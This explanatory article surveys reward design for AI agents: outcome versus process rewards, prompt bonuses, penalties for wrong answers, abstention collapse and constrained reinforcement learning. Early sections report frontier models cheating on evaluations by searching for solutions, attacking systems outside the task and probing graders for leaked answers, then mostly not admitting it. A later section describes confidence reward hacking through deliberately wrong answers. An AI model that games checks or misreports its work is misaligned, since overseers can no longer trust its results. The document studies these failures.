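In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 attempts) for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a dependable check, since most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every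 frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents learned that any work that passed the visible tests would count as acceptable. In the first round, when they had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". In training, a rejected cheat earns a reward of 0 and usually becomes less likely, but these agents copied the method from an example, and the rejection did little to deter them.

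Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare, partly because someone has to decide what counts as cheating, and both human inspectors and AI judges can get this wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known exploits in programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

None of these tests isolates the effect of outcome rewards in training, since the developers' training methods differ in many other ways. But the spread in Gray Swan's results, from under 1% to over 60%, suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating. The UK institute similarly concluded that cheating depends heavily on the training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on how capable the model is.

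### Why developers still pay for results

Outcome rewards cost little to run because a computer can score millions of attempts once a developer has an answer key or a test suite. Chen and colleagues, who favour process supervision, concede that good step-by-step signals are expensive to build, especially where people disagree about what a correct step is.

Rewarding correct results leaves the method open. Someone who scores the steps has to decide in advance which ones deserve credit, and may mark down an unfamiliar step that works. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned by playing against itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It found many of the standard opening sequences that human players use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. A reward for playing like an expert would have discouraged those variations.

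The results can be very good when the problems a model faces in use resemble those in training. On ordinary MATH problems, Chen and colleagues' outcome-supervised models came within 2 percentage points of the process-supervised ones, and the large gap appeared only after the rules changed.

The rules of Go provide a check that is reliable, meaning it rarely gives the wrong verdict, and complete, meaning it covers everything the designer cares about. Many checks are reliable but incomplete. The hidden tests for the billing bug might always be right about whether a customer pays twice and still miss a leak of customer data. Formal proof comes closer to a complete check because a proof checker examines every logical step, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. A developer can often repair an incomplete check by adding tests, and each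 addition removes some exploits, but the agent makes many attempts and needs to find only one remaining gap.

### Promising a model a bonus

The rewards described so far work by changing a model's weights. Some users try a much simpler method and promise the model a tip or bonus in the prompt for a correct answer. The promise isn't used to train the model and nobody pays it, so it can help only if having it in the prompt changes how the model answers.

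In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of offering payment for correct answers on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists give to people to measure effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt was a neutral control, two offered $0.50 per correct answer, and two ruled out payment. One prompt in each of these pairs also told the model that it was a human participant.

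The bonus made almost no difference. Without the human role, accuracy was 68.1% with no payment and 68.6% with the bonus. With the human role, it was 68.6% in both cases, and the control scored 68.5%. Most differences for a single model and task were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and had no consistent direction, so the averages don't conceal large gains in some models offset by losses in others. Some of the paper's statistical tables print p-values above 1, which is impossible, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion without them.

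The models had no room to improve on addition, where they scored 100% under the control prompt, but plenty on Sudoku (25%) and counting zeros (27%). A reasoning model can think for longer or shorter before it answers, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed process. The experiment also capped each response at 2,048 tokens and marked anything longer as wrong, which limited how much extra work an incentive could have produced. No prompt charged for wrong answers, though a charge might have given a model a reason to decline to answer.

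*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared the effect of raising the stakes in the prompt with that of giving the agent more resources. The experiment ran 60 office-style tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, under four conditions each, for 240 runs in all. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and half used a prompt describing a competition in which the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Within each group, half the runs gave a small model one attempt. The other half sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to think, checked every answer and allowed one retry after a failure.

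The small model succeeded on 90.0% of tasks under the neutral prompt and 86.7% under the persuasive one. Chance could easily produce this difference of two tasks (p = 0.62). With the extra resources, the success rate was 100% under both prompts. The 10-percentage-point gain under the neutral prompt (p = 0.032) came at 4.8 times the cost, if the larger model costs four times as much per token, as Su assumes.

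The experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the prompt, because nearly all the failures came from the 15 scheduling tasks and each condition had only one run per task. The resource comparison changed the model, the thinking budget, the checking and the number of tries together, so it can't show which of them helped. Su describes such resources as incentives when an agent can earn or lose them through its record. The agents in this experiment earned nothing, so the gain shows the value of better equipment and a second try but is little evidence about motivation.

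One objection to both studies is that a language model may have no use for $0.50 or a job. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from a given country or adopting a given policy. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the others.

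The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures as competition entries. In each prompt, the researchers promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. They paired an entry written for an outcome that the model had ranked in its top third with one written for an outcome from its bottom third. A panel of three AI judges, which could not see the promises, chose the better entry in each pair. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

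| First prompt, compared with second prompt | First entry's win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, compared with low-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for a strong effort, compared with none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promise of a preferred outcome did no better than chance, and the result was similar when models could reason before writing an essay. The appeal for effort showed that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. Belotti and colleagues had no such comparison, so their result alone could mean that no wording would have helped. Zhou and Ackerman's results are stronger evidence that the promised reward in particular was ineffective, at least for these models, which did not include the most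 capable ones of the time.

The text about consequences had some effect, since models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which emotional appeals improved performance. But based on these experiments, someone who wants better answers from an existing model would probably do better to ask directly for careful work, or to pay for a better model and a second attempt, than to promise a bonus.

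A prompt may have more influence when it describes what the checker will accept, because a statement like "you pass if the tests pass" gives the agent information it can use and a larger promised bonus doesn't. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' study acted on its beliefs about the grader, though those beliefs came from training. Vaid's agents read the acceptance rule in their instructions, and a third of them cheated before seeing any other agent do so, but that figure doesn't show how many would have cheated without the rule.

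## Charging for wrong answers

A bonus for correct answers gives a language model no incentive to answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such invented answers, called hallucinations, begin in pretraining because no pattern in the text lets a model work out arbitrary facts like birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through later training largely because most tests score 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores about 0.003 points on average, compared with 0 for declining to answer.

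Training on the same scores has the same effect. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the birthday question, of which one is a correct guess, four are wrong guesses, and three are "I don't know". With the group-relative advantages from the previous section, the correct guess gets 2.65 and the other seven attempts each get −0.38, so the algorithm discourages "I don't know" and a false date equally.

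### The break-even level of confidence

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L.

This is above zero, the value of declining, only when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 70% sure should decline, because answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. At 80%, answering is worth +0.2. C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

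| Charge for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

A designer who starts from a confidence threshold t can set the charge for a wrong answer at L = t/(1 − t). This charge rises steeply as t approaches 1, which causes problems in training.

Published versions of the rule use different numbers for the same incentive. Dividing the scores +1, 0 and −3 by 4 gives +0.25, 0 and −0.75. Adding 0.75 to each then gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error. The threshold is 75% in all three versions.

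The rule works only as well as the model estimates p. A model that estimates p at 90% but is right 60% of the time will answer, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Like the charge for a failed patch, this charge doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. The next section covers charges on risky actions.

### Stating the charge in the prompt

The simplest way to use the rule is to tell the model about it. Kalai and colleagues proposed adding the threshold and the penalty for wrong answers to the instructions of existing tests. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call these "open rubric" evaluations. They want this approach to replace the usual scoring on well-known benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

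A model told about a charge for wrong answers may not act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts allowed the models to decline and stated a charge of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Raising the charge from 1 to 100 hardly changed either figure. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −1.6 points per question at a charge of 25 and −9.1 at a charge of 100, so it would do better to decline every question.

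The previous section suggested that a prompt may have more influence when it describes what the checker accepts than when it promises a bonus. A stated charge for wrong answers describes the checker, but these models still made little use of it.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that a high rate of declining can be just as misleading. In the experiment, 12 saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions under a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that rate to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should make models decline more often, lowered the rate slightly, both with that line (by 0.8 percentage points) and without it.

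A model that declines nearly everything at every threshold might be rating its own answers as very unlikely to be correct. Moon therefore also estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, using the model's own true-or-false judgement of it, adjusted against known results. A model acting on those estimates at the 50% threshold would have answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. Some decisions were also inconsistent with any fixed estimate of correctness. Without the added line, a model declined at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions.

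In another test, Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. So misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the problem, although two of the four model families gave their own judgement about as much weight as the probability they were given.

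These were small models, and larger ones may respond more. According to Moon, the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 case study declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

### Putting the charge into training

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the charge has to be part of training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps the usual reinforcement learning on checkable answers but replaces the 1-or-0 reward with +1, 0 and −L. They first trained separate copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one for each charge, on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth.

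The copy with no charge almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a charge of 1, errors fell below 2%. That copy declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder levels of the MATH dataset. The last two columns below apply charges of 1 and 10 to the rates they measured.

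| Charge in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average score, errors cost 1 | Average score, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A charge of 1 looks like a good trade-off here because it removed almost half the errors while lowering the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. Compared with no charge, a charge of 10 lost about three correct answers for every error it avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

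A refusal also lets another model try the problem. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the most cautious model first, then to less cautious ones in turn until one answered. This method got 90.0% of the problems right, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the model with no penalty for wrong answers got 91.1% right.

Training was less stable with high charges. On the puzzles, the model with a charge of 10 declined 97% of the easy ones by step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With a charge of 20, the model ended up declining everything.

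### How a model can stop answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this can happen even when the model could answer many of the questions well. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. With a charge of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering an easy question is worth 0.6 points on average and answering a hard one is worth −2.2.

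| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −0.80 |
| Answers half of each kind | −0.40 |
| Answers 1% of each kind | −0.008 |
| Declines everything | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | +0.30 |

The last row is the best policy. But a model's score also rises, from −0.80 towards 0, if it answers fewer and fewer questions of every kind. The reward curve would show steady improvement even as the model became useless.

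Why doesn't training correct this once the model has stopped answering the hard questions? Let P be the probability that the model answers, and v the internal number that controls P, with a higher v making an answer more likely. If answering is worth m points on average, the reward pushes v by

P(1 − P) × m.

The first factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but about 0.001 when P is 0.001. A model that almost never answers produces almost no correct answers for training to reinforce.

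Developers often add a safeguard called a KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. One might expect it to pull the model back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is

−β × P(1 − P) × (v − v₀),

where β is the strength of the penalty and v₀ the original value of v. The same shrinking factor appears in both expressions, so the reward and the safeguard fade together. The model can still escape eventually, but it may take an extremely long time.

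In the class of models that Che and colleagues analysed, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
- The questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, so pressure to decline the hard ones spills over to the easy ones. With a separate setting for each question, the model would learn approximately the right rule.
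- Declining is an action that the model chooses during training.

The first condition alone isn't enough. Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model was 84% accurate when trained without a charge. That is below the thresholds for charges of 10 (91%) and 20 (95%), so answering everything would have lost points under either charge, yet the model trained with a charge of 10 recovered.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 language models with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first word had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could measure the probability of answering directly. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps and was still near zero after 8,000.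 When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three repetitions. This is good evidence that the penalty for errors on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones.

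They ran the 7-billion-parameter version only once. It also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 more. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, it started answering again, and the median returned to 1.0. This fits the prediction of a late escape, but a single run can't show how often larger models recover or how long they usually take. The experiments also used only one family of models and a forced choice at the first word. Models that phrase refusals freely might behave differently.

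### When normalisation changes the charge

The full-model runs above did not divide advantages by the spread of the group's rewards. Many developers do, and Che and colleagues found that this division can replace the designer's chosen penalty for wrong answers without the designer noticing.

Take a group of eight attempts in which seven decline and one gives a wrong answer, with a charge of L. The average score is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8. The wrong answer's advantage is therefore

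(−L + L/8) / (L√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The charge L cancels out, so the one answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. An error now counts as much as a success, as if the charge were 1, and the break-even point moves to 50%. A charge of 3 was meant to make the model decline whenever it was less than 75% sure, but once answers are rare, training encourages it to answer at 60%.

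This applies when a group usually contains no more than one answer. When answers are more common, groups often contain a mix of correct answers, errors and refusals, and the size of the charge still matters. For questions between the two thresholds, Che and colleagues predict that the model will settle at roughly one answer per group, so group size determines how often it declines. They checked the effect by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter decision rule on signals from a real language model, but they have not shown it in a fully trained language model.

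### Asking for confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. Training scores that report, and the threshold applies only when people use the system.

The score has to make an accurate report the best one. A strictly proper scoring rule does this, meaning that the expected score is highest only when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. A common example is the Brier score, which charges the square of the difference between the reported confidence c and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average charges are:

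| Reported confidence | Average Brier charge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

If a model reports confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, the average charge is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = p. The further c is from p, the stronger the correction. Every attempt includes an answer and a reported confidence, so a model can't end up without a signal by refusing to answer.

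Once trained, a system with a charge of 3 would hide the 70% answer and display "I don't know". If the charge later dropped to 1, the system would show the answer without retraining.

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.21. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and found it in training on practical datasets. Adding a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail deliberately. If a correct answer earns an extra reward of α, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of αp − p(1 − p), which is positive only when p > 1 − α. At α =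 0.5, the model still gains by failing deliberately on any question where its chance of being correct is below 50%. At α = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p², which is never lower than the reward for failing deliberately.

Tan and colleagues therefore require the correctness reward to weigh at least as much as the Brier score. Che and colleagues recommend slightly more, because at exactly equal weights a model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence has no incentive to improve. Tan and colleagues also show that some popular rewards that combine correctness with a logarithmic score remain open to the trick at any weight, because on sufficiently hard questions the logarithmic penalty for uncertainty outweighs the small expected reward for trying.

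*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward for reported confidence from the charge for wrong answers. Reporting 70% confidence is equivalent to answering at every threshold up to 70% and declining at every threshold above it. The paper rescales the charge so that it stays finite, then averages the resulting scores over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The result equals a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier charge, so training on reported confidence is like training on every charge at once.

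They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. On a set of very hard problems, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 72% to 90%, and accuracy did not fall. The improvement partly carried over to factual questions, where the figure rose from 56% to 70%, although the model answered only about 6% of those questions correctly.

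In Che and colleagues' test, reports avoided the collapse. During training, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the share reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%. But the researchers used a simple trained detector to read confidence from the model's internal activity, and they did not test whether the remedy works when the model has to write its confidence in words.

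### Training one model to follow any target

Other researchers have tried to make the model itself decide whether to answer or refuse, based on a target such as 90% that the user states in the prompt. Early attempts went badly. Wu, Liu and colleagues varied the target during training and found that the model's refusal rate hardly depended on it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with five different charges stated in its prompts. Its refusal rate changed by 8 percentage points from the lowest charge to the highest, compared with 34 points across separately trained models.

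*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the problem to normalisation, which cancels the effect of the confidence target in any group of attempts with only two different scores. If half the attempts are right and half wrong, every advantage is +1 or −1, whether the target is 50% or 90%. Most groups in the paper's training runs had one or two different scores, so the target rarely affected the updates.

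The researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but this exposed the model to very large charges for wrong answers at high targets. Multiplying all the scores for a given target p by (1 − p) keeps the threshold the same and limits the charge to less than 1. Scaling the scores this way from the start made the model ignore the target again, and never scaling them made training unstable, so they phased the scaling in gradually.

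With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target accuracy went from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to report its confidence using a reward based on correctness and the Brier score. They applied each target to RLCR's confidence reports after training. Neither approach had a clear lead. RLCR scored higher overall at 4 billion parameters (0.235 to 0.214), and the target-following model scored higher at 30 billion (0.261 to 0.236). Both larger models scored below zero on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, so they would have done better by declining every question.

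Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with targets, even though they did not divide by the standard deviation either. They tried several changes to the training of a 14-billion-parameter model, and none produced a consistent gain across three runs. Raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the reward had depended on the target.

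The scoring Terven and colleagues used is a likely reason for the failure. A correct answer earned 1 − t and an error lost t, where t is the target. If all eight attempts give an answer, raising t lowers every score by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the change. He and colleagues get the same scores when they apply their full scaling from the start, which also failed in their tests. Terven and colleagues also trained on far fewer questions, so the scoring may not be the whole explanation.

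They got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate copy to judge its answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this selector let through 30.9% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's confidence let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but still scored slightly worse than declining every question. Moon had a similar problem with a threshold applied outside the model. With the threshold adjusted on TriviaQA and a target of 75%, the model answered 29% of the questions in a different set and also scored worse than declining them all.

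## Charging for risky steps

A company that fears leaks can charge for a risky step, such as opening the live customer database, rather than wait for a leak to happen. So far, the designer has picked the size of such charges by hand, but the designer can also start from the amount of risk the company will accept and work back to the charge.

### Reward under a budget

In a constrained decision problem, each attempt produces a reward and a separate cost, and the designer sets a budget d for the cost. The aim is to find the policy that

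maximises E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d,

where E means the average over many attempts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes this as ordinary reinforcement learning with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what a policy may do.

This example returns to the billing repair, with 100 points for a correct patch and no time charge. The risk of each option is its estimated chance of a breach, which is 0.01 for Careful, 0.02 for Brisk and 0.10 for Shortcut. The company sets a risk budget of 0.05, or five expected breaches per hundred repairs.

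Careful stays within the budget and earns 90 points. But an agent that uses Shortcut for four of every nine repairs and Careful for the other five has an average cost of exactly 0.05 and earns 92.2 points. This mixture earns the most points of any policy within the budget, although it takes a 10% risk of a leak in almost half of its repairs.

### A fixed charge

The simplest way to impose the budget is to subtract a fixed charge for each unit of risk. As before, Careful scores higher than Shortcut once the charge exceeds about 56 points per expected breach. Below that charge, the best policy is always Shortcut, which takes twice the risk the budget allows. Above it, the best policy is always Careful, which leaves four fifths of the budget unused. At the switching point, both options and every mixture of them score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture that uses exactly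 the budget.

*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right fixed charge always solves the constrained problem. Any fixed reward has a best policy that never randomises, but meeting a budget may require randomising. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrol that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. If the weights on the regions are low, the best policy neglects them for the base, and if the weight on one region is high, the best policy never leaves that region. The right policy is among the best only when the weights make all policies equally good.

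Forbidding randomness doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent must use the same method every time, and a fourth option, Masked, works on the live database with customers' names hidden. It produces a correct patch 91% of the time with a 5% risk, which makes it the best single option within the budget. But Masked beats Careful only if the charge is below 25 points and beats Shortcut only above 80, so no charge ranks it first. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same kind of result for a smooth problem in which every fixed penalty leads to a solution that either ignores the limit or overshoots it.

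A fixed charge and a budget lead to the same policy when some charge makes the budget's best policy the only winner. With a budget of 0.01, the best policy is Careful, and any charge above 56 selects it. With a budget of 0.10 or more, the best policy is Shortcut, and any charge below 56 selects it. The charge at which the best policy changes is the budget's shadow price, the reward gained by loosening the budget by one unit. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 therefore gains about 0.56 points.

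Designers rarely know the shadow price in advance. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, it took seven full training runs to find a charge that brought a neural network within one percentage point of the target of using only half its connections. Ramirez and colleagues also object that a charge makes a requirement hard to audit. Anyone can check whether an agent stays under five breaches per hundred repairs, but a charge of 40 points sets no such limit, and cutting it to 30 can look like routine tuning. They limit this argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for mere preferences.

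### A charge that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method changes the charge during training. After each round, it compares the measured average cost C with the budget and updates the charge λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the charge moves. With η = 400, a starting charge of 0 and an agent that always picks the best option, the billing example goes like this:

| Round | Charge | Best option | Cost minus budget | Next charge |
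|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | +0.05 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | Shortcut | +0.05 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | Shortcut | +0.05 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | Careful | −0.04 | 44 |
| 5 | 44 | Shortcut | +0.05 | 64 |

From round 3 onwards, the charge repeats a nine-round cycle in which the agent uses Shortcut four times and Careful five times. The average over a cycle meets the budget exactly, although no single round uses the right mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, continually updating the charge keeps the long-run average within the budget and brings the reward close to the best possible. But a developer who stops updating after any one round is left with an agent that always uses Shortcut or always uses Careful. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the current charge as an input, and keep updating the charge while the agent is in use.

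In real training, the policy also takes time to respond. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe in *CSPO* how the charge stays too low while the agent is breaking the budget, then grows so high that the agent becomes overcautious. Their method adds an extra charge that depends on the size of the current violation and disappears once the agent is back within the budget.

### Blocking the action

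A hard limit, such as withholding the database password, makes the forbidden action impossible. A program can also check each proposed action and replace an unsafe one with the nearest safe one, a method engineers call projection. Either way, the agent doesn't have to learn caution by breaking the rule. But the designer needs a way to tell which actions are unsafe, and a fallback for when no safe action exists.

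Some payoffs work much like a block on a risky step. *MiRL* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, gives a reward only if the tests pass and a judge finds that the agent avoided a specified misbehaviour. Raising the reward can't make the misbehaviour worthwhile, because a success that involves it gets no reward. But the agent can still misbehave, and doing so loses it nothing on an attempt that would have failed anyway.

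*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, combines this kind of gate with penalties. An agent gets no reward if it calls more than one tool in a round, and it loses points for habits such as repeating a search, though its total never falls below zero. This floor has a similar weakness, since an agent whose answer scores zero can repeat searches without losing points.

### Heating buildings three ways

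*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026) compared these approaches on simulated heating and cooling systems. A competition scored each controller on comfort (weight 0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). The researchers treated comfort as a requirement that every zone of a building stay within its temperature band.

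The first tests used a planner, which predicts the effect of each possible action and picks the best. One version was limited to actions predicted to keep the temperature within the band. The others could leave the band but incurred a charge for each degree outside it. The table shows the total loss per step, in thousandths, where lower is better.

| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unfamiliar buildings |
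|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Charge of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Charge of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Charge of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Charge of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A charge that applies only outside the band doesn't need precise tuning, because any charge above the shadow price produces the same behaviour as the hard limit. But the shadow price varies between buildings and climates. The charge of 10,000, which did best in the training scenarios, was 3.9% worse than the hard limit on the unfamiliar buildings, with a gap of 11.6% in Phoenix.

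The hard limit did well partly because the competition's scoring rewarded comfort at about four times the cost of providing it. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006 instead of 0.6, the best charge beat the hard limit by 28%.

They then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, using a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty or projection. The figures are again losses in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

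| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept people comfortable from the start, but energy use and carbon emissions rose late in training. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but the algorithm may have credited the action the network proposed instead of the corrected action the building received.

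The fixed penalty's failure is more surprising, because its weight was well above the shadow price. The policy that scored highest under it would have kept people comfortable, but the network never learned that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak because all the zones in a building shared one reward. The Lagrangian charge strengthened that signal by rising from 1 to between 19 and 30 over the first 400,000 steps, and it kept rising throughout training.

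Only two runs per method went past 400,000 steps, and the three methods' results still overlapped then. The choice between planning and learning also mattered more than the treatment of comfort. On the competition's hidden buildings, the planner with the hard limit had a loss of 0.01185, compared with 0.0354 for the best trained network.

### A robot arm among obstacles

*SafeDojo* (2026) applied the Lagrangian method to a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model practised in video generated by another model, so its mistakes caused no physical damage. A trained detector estimated the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. Each attempt's risk score was the average estimate over its 16 riskiest steps, with a limit of 0.2.

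In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, the arm finished 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best competing method. With obstacles in places it hadn't trained on, the two rates were practically equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

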